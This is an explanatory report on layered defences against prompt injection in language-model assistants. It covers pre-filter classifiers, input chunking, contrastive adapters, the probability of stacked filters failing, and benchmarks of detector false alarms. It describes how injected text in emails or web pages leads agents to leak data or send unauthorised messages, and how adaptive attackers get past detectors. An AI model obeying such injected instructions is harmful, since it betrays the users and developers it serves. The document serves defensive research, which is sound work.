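# Layered defences against prompt injection: classifier pre-filters, input chunking and contrastive adapters, and what they cost ordinary users

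## Prompt injection and the parts of a layered defence

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that reads text and writes a reply. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. Assistants that summarise mail, read web pages or edit files take in text that strangers wrote, and any of it can contain an injection. The software developer Simon Willison named the attack in 2022. Four years later there is still no complete fix, as Ariel Fogel of the security organisation OWASP told a conference (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

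Developers usually defend against prompt injection with a cascade, which is several imperfect defences used in sequence. A small classifier screens the incoming text, another step splits the text into pieces and checks each one, and extra training makes the main model or its detector harder to fool. Each defence also makes mistakes on harmless text, and the user then loses an email, a paragraph or an answer. Research on cascades therefore has to measure both how many attacks a defence stops and how much it disrupts ordinary use.

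### Why a model confuses instructions with data

When an assistant summarises an email thread, the application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the messages into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model processes. Tags label each part as coming from the developer, the user or an outside tool, and the model's makers train it to give those labels different authority.

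Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal activity reflects the labels. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, on identical passages under different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then put an entire conversation about gardening under the user tag. The probes still gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text, so style had overridden the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can operate tools) leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where the probes measured the least to 70% where they measured the most.

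Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries solved that problem by letting the developer fix the structure of the query first, so that the database treats whatever arrives afterwards as a value. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a similar cure for prompt injection, because a language model has no separate categories of instruction and data and only predicts the next token. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to grammar, since a parser can tell SQL code from SQL data but natural language has no grammar that would let a parser separate instructions from data.

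*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same vector space without enforced separation. The proof does not cover models that enforce separation. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with two small models, each trained once in the ordinary way and once with the system prompt, the user's input and the response in separate streams. The multi-stream versions resisted injection better without any security training. The single stream is thus a design choice that future models may drop, and filters and adapters are for models that still use it.

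### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

A direct prompt injection is hostile text that the user types. An indirect injection is contained in an email, document, web page or tool result, and the attacker may have no access to the system. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, knowing that a recruiter's model will read it. Microsoft calls the two types "user prompt injection" and "cross-prompt injection". *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 attack papers, 17 on direct injection and 20 on indirect injection.

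If a filter wrongly flags a request the user typed, the system refuses it outright. When the false alarm is on one email out of forty, the system can drop that email and still answer, although the answer will be incomplete.

Jailbreaking is a different attack, though people often call it prompt injection, which Willison (2024) complained about. By Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, a jailbreak tries to defeat the model's own safety training, for instance to obtain forbidden information, while prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. Some borderline attacks belong to both categories, such as a chat message that poses as the developer's instructions.

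Test results for jailbreaks and prompt injections do not transfer from one to the other. Ye and colleagues report that at most 4% of standard jailbreaks succeeded against gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but 26% of standard injections hidden in a web page did. Some studies of filters and adapters measure only jailbreaks, so their results are weak evidence of how the same defence would handle an email containing an injection.

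### One email thread through the cascade

Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to summarise a thread of forty messages about an office move. Message 23, from a removal firm, contains the firm's quote and a sentence telling the assistant to recommend that firm in any summary. This example is mild, but attackers also use email this way. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate human readers and AI assistants at once.

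The pre-filter receives the thread before the main model does and scores how much the text resembles an attack. It flags the thread if the score is above a threshold the developer has chosen. Here, one injected sentence among forty messages may barely raise the score. If the score stays below the threshold, the whole thread reaches the main model unchanged.

The chunker then cuts the thread into pieces by length or by meaning; in a mail thread, each message is an obvious unit. A checker scores each piece separately, so it is more likely to catch message 23 than if it scored all forty messages together. If the checker flags that message, the application removes it and passes on the rest. The user's summary then omits both the hostile instruction and the price quote in the same message. A finer cut could have removed only the hostile sentence and kept the price. Few defences work that finely.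 Of the 41 that Wang and colleagues reviewed, six locate the attack at the level of a segment or smaller, while eight treat the entire context as one unit and reject all of it.

The adapter is the last layer. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights that developers add to a model while leaving the model's own weights frozen. In the common low-rank form (LoRA), it is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which holds 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,000. In contrastive training, developers train the adapter on pairs of examples, such as the same thread with and without the injected sentence. An adapter in the main model receives whatever the earlier layers let through, possibly including message 23, and does not classify it. If the training worked, the model's summary gives the removal firm's quote and does not recommend the firm. Developers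 can also put an adapter in the detector, where it makes the detector's score more accurate and leaves the main model unchanged.

The response to a flag is a separate choice, and products differ widely. Google explains in a help page for Workspace administrators that its assistant Gemini leaves a suspicious email out of a summary and tells the user that some content is missing. If every message in the request looks suspicious, Gemini blocks the response. Microsoft intervenes earlier. Since a change it announced in July 2026, its mail filter has quarantined messages it identifies as prompt injection, under the same label as high-confidence phishing. A false alarm in that filter withholds the message from the human recipient as well as the assistant.

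The application can also respond more softly, for example by sending doubtful text to a slower and more careful checker. Google describes such a "cascading classifier system" in its Workspace Studio product, along with a check that monitors the prompt, context and output for signs that the system has drifted from its task. The application can also ask the user before acting, which Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes for risky operations such as deleting calendar events. Or it can leave the text in place with a warning. Anthropic does this in "auto mode", a setting in which its model Claude acts without asking permission for each step. When a probe finds a suspicious tool result, it adds a note telling the model to distrust that content. The removal firm's quote would then reach the model despite a false alarm, but a real injection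 would reach it too, and the defence would depend on the model heeding the note.

### Three error rates

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate inputs that a detector wrongly flags. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of attacks that it misses. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal with the defence in place. Invented counts for 1,100 mail threads show how they relate, assuming that the application blocks every thread the detector flags:

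| | Flagged and blocked | Passed to the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate threads | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Threads with an injection | 70 | 30 (the model obeys 6 and ignores 24) | 100 |

The FPR is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The FNR is 30 out of 100, or 30%. The ASR is 6 out of 100, or 6%, because the model ignored most of the injections that reached it. Lowering the detector's threshold would catch more attacks but also block more legitimate threads, so an FNR is hard to interpret without the FPR. When several detectors run in sequence, the combined rates also depend on whether the detectors miss the same attacks.

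*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) recorded the gap between FNR and ASR on a large scale. Participants in a public contest wrote emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send an unauthorised message. In the main phase, 362,000 emails reached the assistant's context. About half of them, 180,000, escaped detection, but only 7,200 of those made the model call the sending tool, and 3,000, fewer than 1% of the 362,000, did so with the right address and content.

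The half is only a rough estimate of the FNR, because some submissions were not genuine attacks and the totals pool five defence set-ups, one of which only marks the untrusted text for the model and detects nothing. Of the emails that made the model send exactly the right message, the detectors flagged 21,400 and missed 3,000, or 12%. Detected emails triggered the tool in about 19% of cases, compared with 4% for undetected ones. Disguising an email well enough to pass a detector seems to have made it less effective against the model. Multiplying the share that escaped detection by the success rate across all emails would therefore predict an ASR of about 3%, four times the real figure.

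A system can resist prompt injection without a detector. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports on a public challenge to extract a confidential file from an assistant by email. The only protection described was a short set of rules in the prompt. Over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails, and the file never leaked. The test used only one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained specifically to resist injection. The assistant was also instructed not to reply to emails, so attackers learned little from their failures. Irarrázaval expects weaker models to do worse.

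Researchers define a successful attack differently, and ASRs measured under different definitions are not comparable. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025), an attack succeeds when the model responds to the injected instruction instead of treating it as data. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model made the correct tool call with the correct arguments, which is much harder to achieve.

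### Fixed attacks, adaptive attackers and field reports

An attack is fixed if its author wrote it without regard to the defence under test and did not revise it afterwards. Tests with fixed attacks are easy to run and repeat, so they are useful for comparing versions of a system. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes running the same simulated attacks with a defence switched on and then off to isolate its contribution.

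The result holds only for the attacks in the set. Meta SecAlign, a model trained against prompt injection, had an attack success rate (ASR) below 5% on established benchmarks, but 32% when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their contest against it. GPT-5's ASR rose from at most 0.2% on earlier agent benchmarks to about 23%. Even these figures come from fixed attacks, since the participants had written their emails against other models. Someone attacking SecAlign directly could start from the emails that already worked. Wang and colleagues see a general mismatch between attack research and the testing of defences. Of the 37 attack papers they reviewed, 14 use automated optimisation, while most evaluations of defences still rely on handwritten templates.

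An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and revises the attack in response. Testing with such attackers gives defenders a better idea of how long the system would hold against someone who keeps trying. The results depend on what the attackers know, what feedback they get after each attempt and how many attempts they are allowed. Participants in the email contest knew which defences they faced, saw which objectives each submission had met and were not penalised for failing. Teams that eventually beat the text classifier needed an average of 89 submissions before their first success, compared with 506 for a language model prompted to act as a judge, though teams varied enormously. A successful adaptive attack proves that a weakness exists, but the system may still have one if the attack fails, because another attacker or more attempts might find it.

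Field reports come from systems in everyday use. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft*, an article for an email trade site, reports that by Microsoft's count its Defender product caught almost 10,000 injection attempts in four weeks. The count is evidence that people send many such emails and that the filter stops some of them. It can't be used to calculate an FNR, because nobody knows how many injections the filter missed, or an FPR, unless someone checks how many of the quarantined messages were harmless. Deployed systems handle the real mix of mail that people send each other, which benchmarks can only imitate, so an operator who audited a sample of that mail could measure false alarms better than a laboratory test could.

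## What probability theory says about stacked filters

The usual argument for stacking filters is that their miss rates multiply. If one filter misses a fifth of attacks and a second misses a fifth of those, only one attack in 25 gets past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula and remarks that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's worth depends on whether the filters miss the same attacks, how rare attacks are and how often the attacker can try. Legitimate text also has to pass every filter, and the share wrongly blocked follows a different formula.

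### Blocking and confirming

In the simplest cascade, any layer may block an input on its own. An attack reaches the model only if every layer misses it, and a legitimate input reaches the model only if no layer flags it. Call a layer's false-negative rate m and its false-positive rate f. Suppose the layers' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one layer makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. Then, for three layers:

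combined FNR = m₁ × m₂ × m₃

combined FPR = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × (1 − f₃)

If, to use invented numbers, three layers each miss 20% of attacks and wrongly flag 2% of legitimate inputs, together they miss 0.2³, or 0.8%, of attacks and wrongly flag 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, of legitimate inputs. A fourth identical layer would cut the misses to 0.16% and raise the false alarms to 7.8%. Per hundred inputs of each kind, it would stop less than one more attack and block nearly two more legitimate inputs.

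A developer can instead require a second stage to confirm the first stage's alarm. Typically a fast filter reads everything and a slower checker reads only what the filter flagged. The combined false positive rate (FPR) is the product of the two stages' rates, so it is lower than either, because both stages have to make the same mistake. Recall, the share of attacks a detector catches, is also multiplied and falls too. In another invented example, the first stage has 98% recall and a 5% FPR, and the second has 95% recall and a 10% FPR. Together they catch 93.1% of attacks, fewer than either stage alone, and wrongly flag only 0.5% of legitimate inputs. If either stage could block by itself, the same two detectors would catch 99.9% of attacks and wrongly flag 14.5% of legitimate inputs.

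A majority vote falls between these rules. With the three invented layers above, it would miss 10.4% of attacks and wrongly flag 0.12% of legitimate inputs. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of injection detectors for web agents, combines detectors both by vote and by flagging an input when any one of them does. The best rule depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with wrongly blocking a user. The makers of Gandalf, a public prompt-injection game, have formalised this trade-off.

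### The original cascade

The idea of a classifier cascade comes largely from Viola and Jones's *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001), although Rowley and colleagues had already built a two-stage face detector. Viola and Jones wanted to find faces in images quickly. A face detector has to examine about 50,000 windows of different positions and sizes in a typical image, of which at most a few dozen contain a face. They therefore started with a very fast classifier that compares the brightness of a few rectangles. They set its threshold low enough to keep every face in a validation set, which meant also keeping 40% of the non-faces. Slower classifiers then examined the remaining windows, and a rejection at any stage was final. The full detector had 38 stages and over 6,000 features, but on a difficult test set it computed an average of only ten features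 per window. In a companion paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones called the first stage a "classification pre-filter".

The face detector is a confirming cascade, because a face has to pass every stage. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004) gives the example of ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces. Together they keep 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, of the faces and about six in a million non-faces. If any layer of a prompt-injection defence can block text, legitimate text also has to pass every layer. Ten filters that each let through 99% of legitimate text would together block about 10% of it, if their errors were independent.

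Viola and Jones measured each stage's error rate on the examples that reached that stage. Multiplying rates defined this way gives the exact combined rate, whether or not the stages are independent. The calculation goes wrong when a developer uses the second filter's miss rate on all attacks as its miss rate on the attacks that the first filter missed, which may be harder. Viola and Jones expected later stages to face harder examples and trained each stage on the mistakes of the stages before it. A developer who combines ready-made filters has only their separate scores until someone tests them together.

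### When layers miss the same attacks

If all three hypothetical layers miss the same fifth of attacks, the second and third add nothing and the combined FNR stays at 20%. The gap between this result and the one for independent layers grows as layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that if safety techniques each fail with a probability of 0.1 and do so independently, the whole stack fails once in ten billion times, which implies ten techniques. If their failures overlapped completely, the stack would fail once in ten times.

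Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that see the same input:

combined FNR = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. If each layer misses 20% of attacks, the formula gives a combined miss rate of 4% when ρ is 0, 12% when it is 0.5 and 20% when it is 1. ρ can also be negative, so two filters that specialise in different attacks can miss fewer than two independent filters would.

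Filters' misses can be positively correlated even when the filters are dissimilar, simply because some attacks are harder than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fifth of attacks are hard, and that each of three layers misses 80% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones. Each layer then misses 20% overall, as before. Even if the layers err independently within each group, all three will miss about half of the hard attacks, and the combined FNR is about 10% instead of 0.8%. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs reliable by having separate teams write several versions. As Yang (2026) recounts in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty alone can make independently developed versions fail together.

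Shared training data adds to the overlap, because an attack missing from a popular dataset is unfamiliar to every detector trained on that dataset. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Send a SCOUT First*, trained five types of detector on one collection of public prompt-injection data and tested them on four categories of attack. All five did worst on "hidden" attacks, missing between 35% and 74% of them. GPT-4o, which they did not train on that collection, missed 14%. This category was also meant to be hard, so the shared data may explain only part of the pattern.

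### Measured correlations

Designers of cascades often estimate the overlap instead of measuring it. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, multiplies estimated bypass rates and adjusts the product with an assumed correlation factor. It argues that the overlap should be small because its seven layers draw on five fields, including cryptography and aviation safety. Alotaibi and Ahmed object to developers inferring independence from how different the mechanisms look.

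Yang's measurements partly support the argument. Yang tested gates that check an agent's proposed actions before they run, using 560 actions that the gates should have blocked. One gate was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the actions would have got past both, and 1.3% did. But two judges that each missed 10.5% had 5.2% in common, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. Two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, while the rules plus a judge were equivalent to about two. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped.

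Mixing mechanisms therefore seems to be better than adding more of the same, but the rules had an advantage in this test because their developers had tuned or patched them on most of the data. On the held-out data, the rules missed 53% of harmful actions, and a filter that misses half lets through half of its partner's misses even if the two are independent. On risky shell commands collected by another team, the overlap between the rules' and judges' misses was about midway between independence and the maximum possible. Yang also found that improving a filter does not always improve the cascade. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. These results are only indirect evidence about input filters because they concern harmful actions rather than injected text.

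Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, attacking each separately with an automated jailbreak search. One safeguard, a guard model trained to recognise harmful text, blocked nearly everything. Every pair of the other six tended to fail on the same harmful requests, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. Most of this overlap came from the requests themselves, some of which the model grants easily, rather than from a weakness the safeguards shared. Two runs of the same search against the model with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, and adjusting for how easily the model grants each request removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards.

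They then attacked the six weaker safeguards together as one stack and succeeded on 57% of requests. When they had attacked each safeguard separately, all six had failed on the same 47% of requests, so that figure already accounts for overlap between their failures.

When layers only pass or block text, overlap between their errors helps ordinary users, because filters that wrongly flag the same text block less harmless text in total. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the seven safeguards one at a time on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, and at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60 of them. If the errors had been independent, the expected number would have been 81. But the full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the seven change the prompt that the model answers, and together they caused refusals that neither caused separately. The combination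 formulas don't account for layers that change the model's behaviour, and can give wrong results when a stack includes them.

The main model is also a layer, since it may ignore an injection that the filters missed. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' email contest, the emails that escaped detection were also less effective against the model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found no such link. It tested two production detectors, and the attacks they missed had a success rate of 39% to 44%, compared with 37% to 46% for the attacks they caught. Zhang and colleagues tested a small agent that obeyed 252 of 255 attacks when it had no defence. It also obeyed all 16 that got past their detectors, so it added no protection.

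### Many pieces and few attacks

Splitting a document gives a filter more chances both to find an injection and to raise a false alarm. Suppose a checker has a 1% FPR on each piece and its errors are independent. A clean document of 50 pieces then has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, chance of at least one false alarm. The forty-message mail thread from the earlier example would have a 33% chance. To keep the rate for the whole 50-piece document at 1%, the checker could wrongly flag only about one piece in 5,000. Viola and Jones had the same problem on a larger scale. An early version of their face detector wrongly flagged one window in 14,084, which amounts to three or four false detections in an image with 50,000 windows.

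Real errors cluster because pieces of the same document resemble each other. An article about prompt injection might trigger the checker on ten pieces and a novel on none, so fewer documents would have a false alarm than the formula predicts. The damage also depends on how the application responds. If it removes only the flagged pieces, the average clean document in this illustration loses half a piece out of 50. Experiments are needed to show how piece size affects detection in practice.

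Even a low FPR produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that a million inputs include 100 attacks and that a detector has 95% recall and a 1% FPR. It catches 95 attacks and wrongly flags 9,999 legitimate inputs, so only about one alert in 106 is real. The general formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem, uses r for recall and b for the base rate, the share of inputs that are attacks:

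share of alerts that are real = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

In the hypothetical pair above, where the second filter must confirm the first, recall is 93.1% and the false positive rate is 0.5%, so about one alert in 55 would be real. With three layers that can each block an input on their own, about one alert in 594 would be real.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 came from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected that nobody would check the alarms at that point.

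Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured a base rate for web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for thousands of typical injection phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. The true number must be higher, since a phrase search misses injections worded differently. The search matched 20,350 pages, so more than half of the matches were false alarms, even though it wrongly flagged only about nine pages per million. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged around 12 million pages in the same crawl.

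### Repeated attempts by an opponent

Even if a defence rarely misses a single attempt, an attacker who can keep trying may well get through. Suppose each attempt has a 0.8% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 55%. Real attempts are rarely independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed's two runs against the same undefended model succeeded largely on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. If nine attackers in ten have a goal that the system never grants and the tenth has an 8% chance per attempt, the average is still 0.8%, but only about 10% of the attackers will have succeeded after 100 attempts each. An attacker who learns from failures can do better than 55%, because the chance of success rises with each attempt.

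Viola and Jones could rely on averages because faces do not change in response to a detector. They tuned their cascade on collected images and wrote that its behaviour depends on the mix of windows in "a typical test set". A filter's miss rate is also an average over the attacks in a test set, but attackers have no reason to send typical attacks. An attacker who finds one message among the 0.8% that the hypothetical cascade misses can send it to every user, and the cascade will miss it every time.

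Measured results differ greatly between kinds of attack. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. At the same threshold, it blocked all 100 prompts that ended in a machine-generated string and none of 100 prompts made of fluent sentences. A second layer can still make the attacker's work harder, because one message has to get past both filters, and a message shaped for the first may be easy for the second to catch. How much harder it gets depends on the attack. Against the guard model, 3% of attacks succeeded with Alotaibi and Ahmed's first search method and 19% with a second, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, although the second method had only a thirtieth of the search budget.

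## Benchmark tests of classifier pre-filters

The formulas for cascades use each filter's error rates as inputs. For the pre-filter, which is the first layer, those rates usually come from benchmarks, which are collections of text that researchers have labelled as attacks or harmless. The same pre-filter can make almost no errors on one benchmark and block a third of the harmless text in another.

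### Rules, encoders and scores

The simplest pre-filter is a list of text patterns. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, published one in full, with a weight for each kind of pattern. Text that tries to override earlier instructions gets 3.6 points, and text that uses encoding or disguise gets 2.8. If both occur, the filter adds another 2.0, for a total of 8.4. It subtracts a point when the text merely discusses prompt injection. The operator can see which rules fired, but rules match only the phrasings their writers anticipated. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested a rule set on 8,276 attacks from three collections not used to design it. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly override instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections without the usual keywords.

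Many pre-filters therefore use an encoder, a small language model that reads a passage and outputs a classification instead of a reply. Meta released a well-known example, Llama Prompt Guard 2, in 2025, in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model breaks the text into tokens, reads up to 512 of them and outputs a score between 0 and 1. In an example on Meta's documentation page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt attempt to override instructions scores 1.000. The application blocks any text that scores above its threshold. Texts longer than 512 tokens have to be split first, which changes the error rates again.

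Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* reports that each check on a data-centre chip takes 92 milliseconds with the larger version and 19 with the smaller. Meta trained both on harmless web text and user prompts, public collections of attacks, synthetic injections and material from its own attempts to break earlier versions. The training penalises wrong answers, as is usual, but also extreme outputs on harmless prompts, to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text.

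Prompt Guard 2 labels text "malicious" only if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version had a separate label for embedded text that a model might follow by accident, but Meta dropped that label as too broad to be useful. In the earlier office-move example, the removal firm's email asks the assistant for a recommendation without telling it to disregard anything. The request is an injection, but it may well fall outside what Prompt Guard 2 is meant to catch.

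### Performance at a 1% false-positive rate

Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The trouble is that the AUROC averages over every FPR from 0 to 100%, and few operators could tolerate more than the first few per cent. The range below 1% makes up a hundredth of the area. A detector that caught nothing up to a 1% FPR and everything beyond it would have an AUROC of 0.99. Measured results come surprisingly close to this extreme:

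| Detector | Test set | AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | Meta's private jailbreak test | 0.987 | 21% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Same | 0.995 | 89% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Same | 0.998 | 98% |
| RoBERTa encoder | Same sources as its training data | 0.982 | 55% |
| Word-frequency model | Injections and harmless lookalikes | 0.923 | 23% |
| DeBERTa encoder | Same | 0.878 | 35% |
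| RoBERTa encoder | Standard injection benchmark | 0.840 | 10% |

The first three rows are Meta's results and the last four are Akinrele and Gowda's. Between the two versions of Prompt Guard, AUROC rose by about one point while recall at a 1% FPR more than quadrupled, which Meta attributes to the new training penalty.

Akinrele and Gowda trained their detectors on only 694 prompts and averaged the results over three splits. The 55% for RoBERTa is fragile because its test had only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% FPR allowed no false alarms. The lookalike test had 339 harmless prompts and the standard benchmark had 1,993. On the lookalikes, the word-frequency model had a higher AUROC than DeBERTa but caught fewer attacks at a 1% FPR, although DeBERTa's figure varied widely between splits. A ready-made classifier from the security company ProtectAI caught none of the attacks in the lookalike test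 at a 1% FPR, but on the standard benchmark it beat the other detectors in the comparison at both 1% and 5%. The ranking of detectors therefore depends on both the test set and the rate of false alarms an operator will accept.

Akinrele and Gowda chose the threshold that gave the highest macro-F1 on a validation set. F1 combines precision, the share of alerts that are real, with recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the attack and harmless classes. This gives both classes equal weight, though an operator may care more about one. Meta instead limited the loss of utility when it tested detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office-like tasks with injections in their tool results. At thresholds that reduced the agent's utility by 3%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model prevented 81% of attacks, the smaller one 78% and ProtectAI's classifier 22%.

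### NotInject and PIGuard

Over-defence means flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack. A typical example is a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, drew attention to the problem with a test set called NotInject. They picked out words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary prompts, and a language model and three human evaluators filtered the list down to 113 trigger words. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, with equal numbers containing one, two and three trigger words.

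The first version of Prompt Guard accepted just three of the 339 harmless sentences. ProtectAI's classifier wrongly flagged 43% of them. Llama Guard 3, Meta's general safety classifier, flagged almost none, but it caught only 28% of the attacks in Li and Liu's other tests.

Li and Liu also built a detector to fix the problem. They first trained an encoder on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 attacks. Then they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so the encoder had wrongly learned to associate any token it flagged with attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts using these tokens, and Li and Liu added them to the training data and retrained the encoder from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences wrongly flagged fell from 36% to 13%, while recall on attacks rose from 76% to 77%. Continuing to train the old encoder instead lowered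 the share only to 32%. An earlier step, adding attacks in 17 formats such as emails and spreadsheets, had improved recall by six points but raised false alarms from 25% to 36%.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) renamed the detector PIGuard in the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *PIGuard*. It performed almost as well as GPT-4o, a far larger model, and took 15 milliseconds per check, compared with eight seconds for GPT-4o.

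*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) cites this work as the reason for its own tests on harmless lookalikes. Newer general-purpose safety classifiers raise far fewer false alarms on NotInject than the detectors of 2024. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports none for its own LLaDA-Guard. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard flagged no sentences with one trigger word, and Granite flagged 1.8%. On sentences with three trigger words, the rates rose to 2.7%, 3.5% and 10.6% respectively. But these classifiers look for many kinds of unsafe content, and as with Llama Guard 3, a low false-alarm rate doesn't prove that they detect injections. Munirathinam's rule set, which is designed specifically to detect injections, flagged 0.9% of NotInject. Adding a detector that matches reworded versions of known attacks improved recall on other data but raised that figure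 to 3.8%.

### PIDS-Bench

NotInject is small, and a language model wrote all of it. Li and Liu warn that it may understate over-defence in fields such as healthcare and finance. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) compared harmless prompts written for a test with prompts taken from public collections, and found that the source of the prompts mattered a great deal.

Shire and Kim's benchmark contains 40,479 different prompts. The main corpus of 35,000, about half of them attacks, is divided into training, validation and test sets. Most attacks come from three public datasets, and the rest are paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini, which also reworded the harmless prompts. Shire and Kim kept all versions of a prompt in the same set so that no detector could train on a paraphrase of a test prompt. Five further sets, which test particular weaknesses, cover harmless prompts about security, disguised attacks,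 specialist subjects, unusual formats and rarer types of attack.

The set of harmless security prompts contains 1,472 prompts. Shire and Kim wrote 600 of them to imitate attacks, in eight styles that include security lessons and policy discussions. They chose the other 872 by topic from three public collections of conversations and instructions. Two annotators separately labelled a sample of 200 prompts from the whole set and agreed on whether 199 of them were harmless, so mislabelled attacks can't explain the high false-positive rates that followed.

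Shire and Kim tested seven detectors. They trained a word-frequency model and two encoders, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, on their own corpus. They trained each encoder five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. Of the four ready-made detectors, ProtectAI's classifier and DeBERTa-PI specialise in injections, while Shire and Kim treat Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 as broader safety tools. The last three columns of the table give the share of harmless prompts that each detector wrongly flagged at its default threshold, or at 0.5 for the three trained on the corpus.

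| Detector | F1 on ordinary test | Public security prompts | Specially written security prompts | Reformatted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31% | 48% | 81% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46% | 48% | 78% |
| Word-frequency model | 0.966 | 46% | 33% | 79% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8% | 41% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 83% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 24% | 10% | 22% |
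| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.539 | 10% | 22% | 33% |

DeBERTa flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts in the ordinary test, but 25 times that share of public prompts about security. The two broader tools raised fewer false alarms than most of the specialists, but caught only 37% and 42% of ordinary attacks. ProtectAI's classifier had the best balance on the public prompts, catching 86% of ordinary attacks and flagging 8% of those prompts. A plain keyword matcher, which Shire and Kim ran for reference, did worst. It caught 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test and still flagged 23% of the security prompts.

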